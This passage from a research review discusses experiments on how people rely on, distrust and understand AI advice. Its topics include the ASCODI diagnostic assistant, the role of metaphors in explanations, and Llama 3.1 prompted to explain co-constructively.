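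So people's stated preferences did not predict what they did. Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that participants thought carefully when asked for a preference and paid less attention to the description while working through 40 cases. They also concede that the description may have been too weak a signal, particularly because all participants could judge the features directly. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat a model they had helped to build, because choosing one of three labels is a much smaller contribution.

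Participants relied on the model more in the task where its advice helped them less, which is worrying for anyone who designs decision support. They followed the advice 54% of the time in the medical task and 38% of the time in the football task. When they disagreed with the model, its advice was right in only 53% of the medical cases, compared with 69% of the football matches. They had little chance to do better, because the researchers gave them no feedback between cases and no information about the model's accuracy.

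### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that a system should often give no recommendation. Under his approach, evaluative AI, the user considers the possible answers and asks for evidence for and against each. This is meant to help people think the decision through instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024; journal version 2025) tested the central part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 characteristics of a person, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. Each made four estimates and could earn up to £6 for accuracy on top of a £3 fee. The system presented Shapley values as evidence, in bar charts and text. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score,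 the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Help given | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

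Evaluative AI had the worst average accuracy, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Participants in all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than those without help, though they did not report a higher mental load. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 did so in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without help named 3.1 characteristics on average and those with evaluative AI only 1.6. This suggests that people relied on the system for some of their thinking even though it gave no recommendation.

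Any form of help based on the model could add little, because the model's own Brier score was 0.178 and 44% of the participants without help did better. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were also noisy. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this kind of task, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Miller also intended his approach for important decisions by people who know their field, whereas these participants were laypeople guessing incomes.

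Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) also explore evaluative AI in *From Evidence to Decision*. Kornowicz cites an experiment from this line of work in which evaluative AI improved judgements of house prices without taking more time. That task had only six features, and participants saw some of the evidence from the start. Evidence may help more when there is little of it and people don't have to ask for it, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

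### What healthy distrust means

Participants in these experiments often followed advice without knowing when it was wrong. Project C01 studies what its researchers call healthy distrust, an attitude that might protect people from this.

In *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) distinguishes distrust from low trust. Peters prefers a model from organisational research that treats trust and distrust as two related dimensions over the most common model in automation research, which puts them at opposite ends of one scale. Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, while distrust is a hesitation to rely on it that comes with scepticism and watchfulness. Someone who has never heard of a system may have neither. A driver who follows a navigation app but also checks the road signs has some of both. A single scale would not distinguish this driver from someone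 with no strong feelings about the app.

Healthy distrust also differs from appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person can do this by luck. Healthy distrust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, and a user who has it may still follow advice after checking it and finding it sound.

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that the way an organisation uses a system can also be a reason to distrust it. They imagine a health insurer that estimates its customers' risk of illness in order to raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer has good reason to distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. Making the system more accurate would not remove that reason. C01's experiments only concern distrust of advice that may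 be wrong, which is easier to test because the experimenter knows the right answer.

### Telling people to be careful

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) examined whether telling people beforehand to be sceptical helps them do better with faulty advice. They ran four experiments with 131 participants in total. In two, participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and in the other two they judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task had a laboratory and an online version.

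Participants first classified 216 images alone. In a second session they received advice that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks before returning to 90%. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but made some errors. They also told one group that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

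The researchers assessed performance with $d'$, a measure of how well a person tells two categories apart, regardless of any preference for one answer. A value of 0 means guessing, and 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for someone without such a preference. Average $d'$ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. The improvement was 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, so the instruction did not help. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit.

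Separating correct from incorrect advice shows why. The sceptical group gained about 0.13 less in $d'$ from correct advice, a statistically credible difference. Incorrect advice harmed them about 0.07 less, but that could be chance. They had become a little more reluctant to follow advice in general, without getting better at spotting errors.

The paper's counts of accepted and rejected advice imply that participants gave the right answer in about 79% of cases in both groups, while the advice was right in about 80%. People and AI together thus did no better than the AI would have done alone. According to the abstract, participants' trust rose after the advice got worse, but according to the results section it fell, so the study is not reliable evidence of how trust changed.

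*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), from outside the centre, reports a more hopeful result. In one experiment, a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one particular type of image. In the first phase, warned participants misjudged these images almost as often as unwarned ones (32% against 35%), but in the second phase the gap was wider (15% against 24%). One possible reason for the different result is that these errors followed a pattern. Peters and Scharlau distributed theirs at random, so participants could not learn when to be suspicious.

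### Visual attention as a sign of distrust

Questionnaires and counts of accepted advice show little about how closely people check a system while using it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) therefore investigated in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* whether visual attention could serve as an additional indicator. Participants judged which of two things appeared first, and the researchers used a mathematical model to estimate from these judgements how much attention a person has available and how it is distributed.

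The first experiment tested whether attention depends on how hard an image is to classify. Difficulty did not affect the total amount of attention, but easier images received a larger share of it, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. A further analysis of data from their second experiment supported this finding. The researchers note that time pressure in the task may have influenced the direction of the effect. For now, the finding makes attention hard to use as a measure of distrust. If an easy image attracts attention just because it is easy, a longer look at a piece of advice need not mean that the user doubts it.

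### Why distrust is hard to foster, and the plans to 2029

According to Paderborn University, C01 "demonstrated that distrust is not easily fostered". The evidence supports this for a single instruction at the start of a task, which is a reason not to rely on the general disclaimers that chatbots display. The evidence is less informative about explanations, the project's original subject, because Peters and Scharlau deliberately showed none. They wanted nothing else to influence how people treated the advice. Unlike a general warning, an explanation might show which particular answer deserves doubt.

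Several of the project's papers, listed in Paderborn University's *TRR 318 ; TP C01*, are about models with a reject option, which withhold a prediction when they are too uncertain. In one of them, *"I do not know! but why?"* (2023), Artelt, Visser and Hammer use examples to explain why a model has rejected a case.

Until June 2029, the C01 researchers plan to develop "perplexing" explanations for people who write academic texts with a language model, and a tool that generates these explanations automatically. Judging by the name, they are meant to make writers stop and think. A fair test would have to count both the errors writers catch and the sound suggestions they reject, because the earlier instruction failed to balance the two.

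C02 is moving from predictions to recommendations that a system learns from partial feedback. A bank, for example, finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but never learns whether those it rejected would have. If it trains a model only on the loans it granted, it may go on rejecting people who would have repaid. The remedy is exploration, which here would mean granting some doubtful loans to see whether they are repaid, at the risk of losing money. TRR 318's researchers want to find out whether the AI, the human or both together should select these test cases. They also plan to take into account how decision makers understand the problem.

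## Explanation in dialogue: medical diagnosis, metaphors and language models

The computer scientists in Project C05, led by Philipp Cimiano and Stefan Kopp in Bielefeld, are building a system to assist doctors with differential diagnosis, which means comparing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. The system, called ASCODI ("assistive co-constructive differential diagnosis system"), chooses the next question for each patient individually and comments on the doctor's reasoning along the way. With a scoring list, by contrast, a doctor checks the same features in the same order for every patient.

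### A consultation with ASCODI

In *Making Better, More Explainable Medical Diagnoses with AI*, Tornede describes a demonstration in which the doctoral researcher Dominik Battefeld played the doctor. The simulated patient was a 32-year-old woman with a severe cough. Battefeld looked through the information on the screen and asked what to do next. ASCODI recommended checking for fever and vomiting and showed how likely various illnesses were. When Battefeld tried to delete one hypothesis, a warning appeared that it was too early to rule it out.

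Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues, in *ASCODI* (2024), explain how an earlier version works. To recommend a check, it looks for the largest mutual information, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis:

$$I(D;X) = H(D) - \sum_x P(x)\, H(D \mid X = x).$$

Here $D$ is the diagnosis, $X$ is the finding to check and $H$ is the entropy, which the scoring lists also use. Suppose illnesses A and B are equally likely, so that $H(D) = 1$. If 80% of patients with A but only 20% of those with B have a fever, checking for fever should lower the entropy to 0.72, a gain of 0.28. If 50% of patients with A and 40% of those with B vomit, asking about vomiting gains less than 0.01. ASCODI would recommend the fever check and recalculate the gains after the answer.

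The warnings depend on whether the doctor's decision is justified. ASCODI measures how much more probable the findings are if a diagnosis is true than if it is false. It also requires the doctor to have checked a minimum share of the features closely related to the current hypotheses. A diagnosis that fits everything known so far can therefore still trigger a warning if the doctor has checked too few of these features. For milder disagreements, a green or red arrow shows that the system ranks a hypothesis higher or lower than the doctor does, and the doctor can ask why. Doctors can overrule any warning because they are legally responsible for the decision.

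The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a model that links risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. The 2024 version covered sudden loss of consciousness, which usually results from an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) or a seizure with psychological causes (psychogenic seizure). It learned from the records of real patients, 300 of them from an earlier British study. The data for the later prototype included 1.3 million simulated patients, according to Tornede. Simulation solves the shortage of data, but simulated patients show only the links between symptoms and diseases that their makers put in, so good results on them would be weak evidence of performance on real patients with unusual symptoms.

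### A model of how doctors reason

Battefeld and colleagues start from estimates that about 10% of diagnoses are wrong and that errors in thinking contribute to roughly three-quarters of these. Existing remedies have had mixed success. In one study they cite, checklists improved doctors' reasoning on difficult cases but worsened it on simple ones. The Bielefeld team therefore wants ASCODI to adapt the timing and content of its help to the doctor's reasoning, and to counter any bias that the doctor's behaviour suggests, such as anchoring (clinging to a hypothesis despite contrary findings) or premature closure (ending the search too early).

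ASCODI can record a doctor's questions and changes of opinion, but it has to infer the reasoning behind them. To help with this, the researchers designed a simulated doctor that chooses, at each step, the question or change of opinion that promises the strongest support for its hypotheses. This support depends on the findings so far, further symptoms the simulated doctor assumes because similar patients in its memory had them, and the regret it would expect from missing a severe disease. The researchers plan to run this model many times with a known bias built in, then train a classifier to recognise the bias from the sequence of actions.

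The classifier would thus learn from simulations based on a theory of biased doctors rather than from data on real ones. If real anchoring differs from the simulated kind, ASCODI will misjudge its users. The model was still incomplete in 2024, but TRR 318's *Project C05* lists a 2025 conference paper on implementing it.

The team has collected real data on doctors' reasoning, which are scarce. *Revealing the Dynamics of Medical Diagnostic Reasoning as Step-by-Step Cognitive Process Trajectories* (Battefeld, Mues et al., 2024) reports a study in which four epilepsy specialists, with an average of 19 years of experience, each diagnosed ten simulated patients. Every patient had 192 items of information, and the doctors had to type in what they wanted to know. After each answer, the program asked them to update or confirm their list of hypotheses.

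The specialists worked very differently. One listed hypotheses almost immediately, while another gathered information first and formed an opinion near the end. They got 27 of the 40 diagnoses right. They identified every epileptic and psychogenic seizure and six of eight faints, but only four of eight sleep disorders and one of eight metabolic disorders. In one of the missed faints, the doctor had the correct hypothesis from the start, added psychogenic seizure as another after reading ten examination reports, and then chose the seizure, although both hypotheses had the same likelihood.

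Battefeld and colleagues see signs of bias in such sequences, including a preference for common diseases. But this preference lowered the doctors' accuracy in the study mainly because the researchers had included two patients with each condition. In a clinic where epilepsy is much more common than metabolic disorders, it would often lead to the right answer. The researchers accept that their choice of patients may explain the low accuracy. This is also a difficulty for ASCODI, which must distinguish bias from sound experience.

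None of the four specialists ever removed a hypothesis from the list, so the warning in Battefeld's demonstration against deleting one too early would never have appeared in these 40 diagnoses. A suggestion to consider a metabolic disorder might have prevented some of the seven errors there. With four doctors, this is only weak evidence that ASCODI's suggestions of overlooked diseases are more useful than its warnings about rejected ones.

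### How doctors judge the explanations

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians from two epilepsy centres to judge explanations for ten real cases. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis and reasons. They then rated three kinds of generated argument, each built from a sentence template with two features per statement:

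- An attribution argument gives the features that support the diagnosis, for example: because the patient felt dizzy on standing up and recovered quickly, a faint is most likely.
- A counterfactual argument describes how the features would have to differ for each of the other two diagnoses to be more likely.
- An exclusion argument gives features that rule out each of the other two.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the most comprehensible and plausible. They rated all three kinds of argument as moderately good or better overall, but most would not use a similar explanation with a colleague. The two main reasons they gave in interviews were that they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and that the arguments had the same form however difficult the case was. In their own explanations, the physicians most often described a case as typical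 of its diagnosis, and they often also ruled out alternatives or combined several kinds of reason.

Physicians who themselves rule out alternatives gave low ratings to arguments that did the same, so the form of the argument was probably not the main problem. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the explanations need to be more specific to the case. The study cannot show whether any of the explanations improves a diagnosis, because in at least eight of the ten cases all participants who answered had already agreed on the right diagnosis. The arguments were also better than raw XAI output, since the researchers replaced features that medical experts had not marked as relevant.

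In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues tested how long such an explanation should be in a larger experiment, although with lay participants and loans instead of patients. The 280 participants, recruited online, saw explanations with one, two or three features. More than 80% of the understandability ratings were positive for two features, compared with under 75% for one, and three features did slightly worse than two. Participants agreed that the explanation was detailed enough in about 35% of cases with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three. The researchers describe medium complexity as a "sweet spot". The experiment measured how understandable the explanations seemed but did not check whether participants had understood them, and an epilepsy specialist may well want more detail than a layperson judging a loan.

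### Supporting the doctor or supplying the diagnosis

No published study yet shows how doctors perform with ASCODI. Tornede reports open questions, including how the system changes doctors' behaviour, whether the collaboration works in practice and whether doctors come to rely on it too much. Paderborn University has announced comprehensive testing for 2026 to 2029 and an extension in which doctor and system jointly build arguments for and against a hypothesis.

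The case for leaving the diagnosis to the doctor has become harder to make. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. If an AI is that much more accurate, a doctor who weighs its arguments and then decides independently may do worse than one who accepts its answer. In the C01 experiments on faulty advice, too, people working with the AI did no better than the AI would have done alone.

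There are still reasons to support a doctor's reasoning. The doctor is responsible for the decision and has to justify it to patients and colleagues. When a patient has lost consciousness, much of the evidence also comes from talking to the patient, who remembers little, and to a witness who was frightened. A simulated case already contains their answers, so it does not test how well anyone obtains them. ASCODI is also intended for experienced neurologists rather than generalists.

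These points justify keeping a doctor involved, but they don't show that ASCODI's way of involving one is best. A useful trial would compare doctors using ASCODI with doctors who receive a diagnosis and reasons from a strong current model, as well as with unaided doctors. It should include cases in which the system is wrong, because catching such errors is the main benefit that reasoning support could offer over a bare answer. The Bayesian network is replaceable, so the team can improve the diagnostic part and keep the rest. Bielefeld University describes the goal as a system that combines large language models with cognitive modelling.

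### What a metaphor highlights and hides

The eight physicians shared a professional vocabulary with the system's designers. People without that vocabulary often understand abstract things through metaphors, which describe them in terms of something more concrete. In Project C04, the psychologist Ingrid Scharlau and the computer scientist Henning Wachsmuth study what metaphors highlight and conceal in an explanation.

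An algorithm is often compared to a recipe. For a bank's lending model, the applicant's data are the ingredients, the calculations are the steps and the decision is the dish. This comparison highlights that the procedure is fixed and that the same data lead to the same result. It hides that the model derived the steps from earlier loans, without anyone writing them down, and may have picked up past unfairness. Calling the algorithm a gatekeeper emphasizes its power over the applicant but hides the employees who chose the threshold. The choice of metaphor may also affect whether a customer asks to see the steps or asks for a way around the gatekeeper. According to the Hannover research centre L3S, C04's researchers study this whole range of metaphors for one concept.

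Wachsmuth's group trained language-processing models to analyse metaphors. In *Back to the Roots* (2022), Sengupta, Alshomary and Wachsmuth predicted the source of a metaphor from a sentence, for instance money in "spending time". Their follow-up with Scharlau, *Modeling Highlighting of Metaphors in Multitask Contrastive Learning Paradigms* (2023), also predicted the aspect that the metaphor highlights, such as the effort that goes into the time spent. Predicting both together worked better than predicting each separately, which makes sense if the source largely determines what is highlighted.

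### Who uses metaphors, and for whom

*When to use a metaphor* (Scharlau, Körber and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experts use more metaphors with beginners, as would be expected if metaphors make abstract things accessible. The study used 24 videos from the magazine *Wired*, in each of which an expert explains a topic such as black holes or blockchain to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and another expert. Two coders went through about 98,000 words and marked a word as a metaphor if its basic meaning was more concrete than the intended one, such as "silos" for separate scientific disciplines. They left out established technical terms, including "black hole", and counted a metaphor only once if a speaker repeated it within a turn.

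The result contradicted the hypothesis. Metaphors made up 5.7% of the explainers' words on average, and the share rose by about half a percentage point with each level of listener expertise. The increase was statistically clear between listeners at least three levels apart, such as a child and a graduate student.

Metaphors may still be useful to beginners, since the count treats a faded expression like "giving information" the same as a vivid image on which a whole explanation is based. Scharlau and colleagues suggest from examples that the type of metaphor changes too. With children, explainers used mostly conventional metaphors, along with literal examples such as a tree for a fractal, while experts used striking metaphors among themselves without explaining them. This may be because listeners need to know which parts of a comparison to ignore, and experts already do. A system that simply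 added metaphors for beginners would not be copying what these experts did.

Metaphors also shape ideas of what explaining is. The phrase "giving an explanation" implies that the explainer hands over a finished object and the explainee only receives it. *Is explaining more like showing or more like building?* (2025) analyses 300 German and 263 English texts in which people completed the sentence "Explaining is like…". The researchers examined how many people act in each metaphor, whether the action goes back and forth, and whether it changes the thing explained. The metaphors lacked collaboration, two-way exchange, repetition and joint construction, which are all part of the centre's idea of co-construction.

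The researchers see a risk that such language encourages developers to build one-way systems. The study offers no evidence of that effect, and its instructions may have influenced the answers. Participants had to explain in writing what explaining means to an imagined peer who had no idea, which is itself a one-way explanation. TRR 318's *How Metaphors Bring Us Closer to Explaining* describes a guidebook by Scharlau and Philip Porwol that discusses alternatives such as a couple dance. In a dance both partners have to act and respond, although the metaphor hides the difference in knowledge that makes an explanation necessary.

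*Framing what and how to think* (2026), a C04 paper by Porwol, Körber and colleagues, examines the metaphors that lay people use for algorithms. In the period up to 2029, the team plans to generate metaphorical explanations and adapt them to the explainee's background and reactions, according to Paderborn University. A metaphor that helps one person may mislead another, and a follow-up question can show whether the metaphor has helped or misled the explainee.

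### Language models as explainers

A language model can produce a metaphor on request and answer questions about it. To find out whether it also adapts to the person asking, Fichtel and colleagues had 277 people chat with Llama 3.1 for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the model only to explain the topic. For the rest, they also instructed it to use monitoring (tracking what a partner has understood) and scaffolding (adjusting the help), and defined both terms in the instructions.

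After the chat, participants took a comprehension test in which they judged 14 statements about the topic as right or wrong. They also answered five multiple-choice questions that tested enabledness, the ability to act on what they had learned, and rated how co-constructive the model had been.

| Average result | Simple instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
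| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Co-construction rating (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Comprehension, correct answers | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness, correct answers | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the detailed instructions, the model asked more questions to check understanding, and participants contributed more. Their ratings show that they noticed the difference, but they did not understand the topic significantly better. Scores were more spread out than with the simple instructions, so the approach may have helped some people and hindered others.

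The researchers measured scaffolding by comparing the model's language before and after a participant signalled that they did not understand. On a standard readability index, the explanations became about 10% simpler for sleep and 9% simpler for black holes, but more than twice as complex for Quarto. These figures rest on only 14 exchanges, two of them about Quarto. Simpler wording is also just one way to adapt. A good explainer might instead choose a new example and describe it in longer sentences.

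Fichtel and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to the model's weak scaffolding, not to a flaw in the idea of co-construction. That may be right, since earlier tutoring systems that adapted to their users did improve learning. Still, the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. It also cannot show whether the dialogue itself helped, because no group read a fixed text for comparison. The researchers tested only Llama 3.1, and finding out whether the much stronger models that have replaced it adapt better would require repeating the experiment.

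### Training a model to co-construct

In Project C07, Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo and Wachsmuth want to build this ability into the model through training instead of instructions. Paderborn University describes fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model to explain in dialogue while keeping track of the state of the conversation. According to TRR 318, the system should recognise what the user has understood and where uncertainties remain. This would be a practical version of $M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])$, the explainer's model of the explainee's understanding. Rohlfing and colleagues left open how to compute it.

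The state of the conversation would also guide retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes relevant passages to the language model. Suppose a user believes that black holes suck in everything around them and asks whether the Sun could become one. An ordinary search, which depends mainly on the latest question, would return passages about the mass of stars. C07's system might also fetch a passage explaining that planets would keep their orbits around a black hole with the Sun's mass.

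To train for this, the team needs a reliable way to determine what a user has understood at each point, which is difficult because people often say they follow when they don't. It also needs a suitable measure of success. Llama 3.1 with the detailed instructions asked more checking questions and got higher ratings for co-construction, but it didn't improve comprehension, and training that rewarded either could produce a model that performs the same way. It would be safer to reward what users can explain or do afterwards. The trained model would also need to outperform a strong current model given carefully written instructions.
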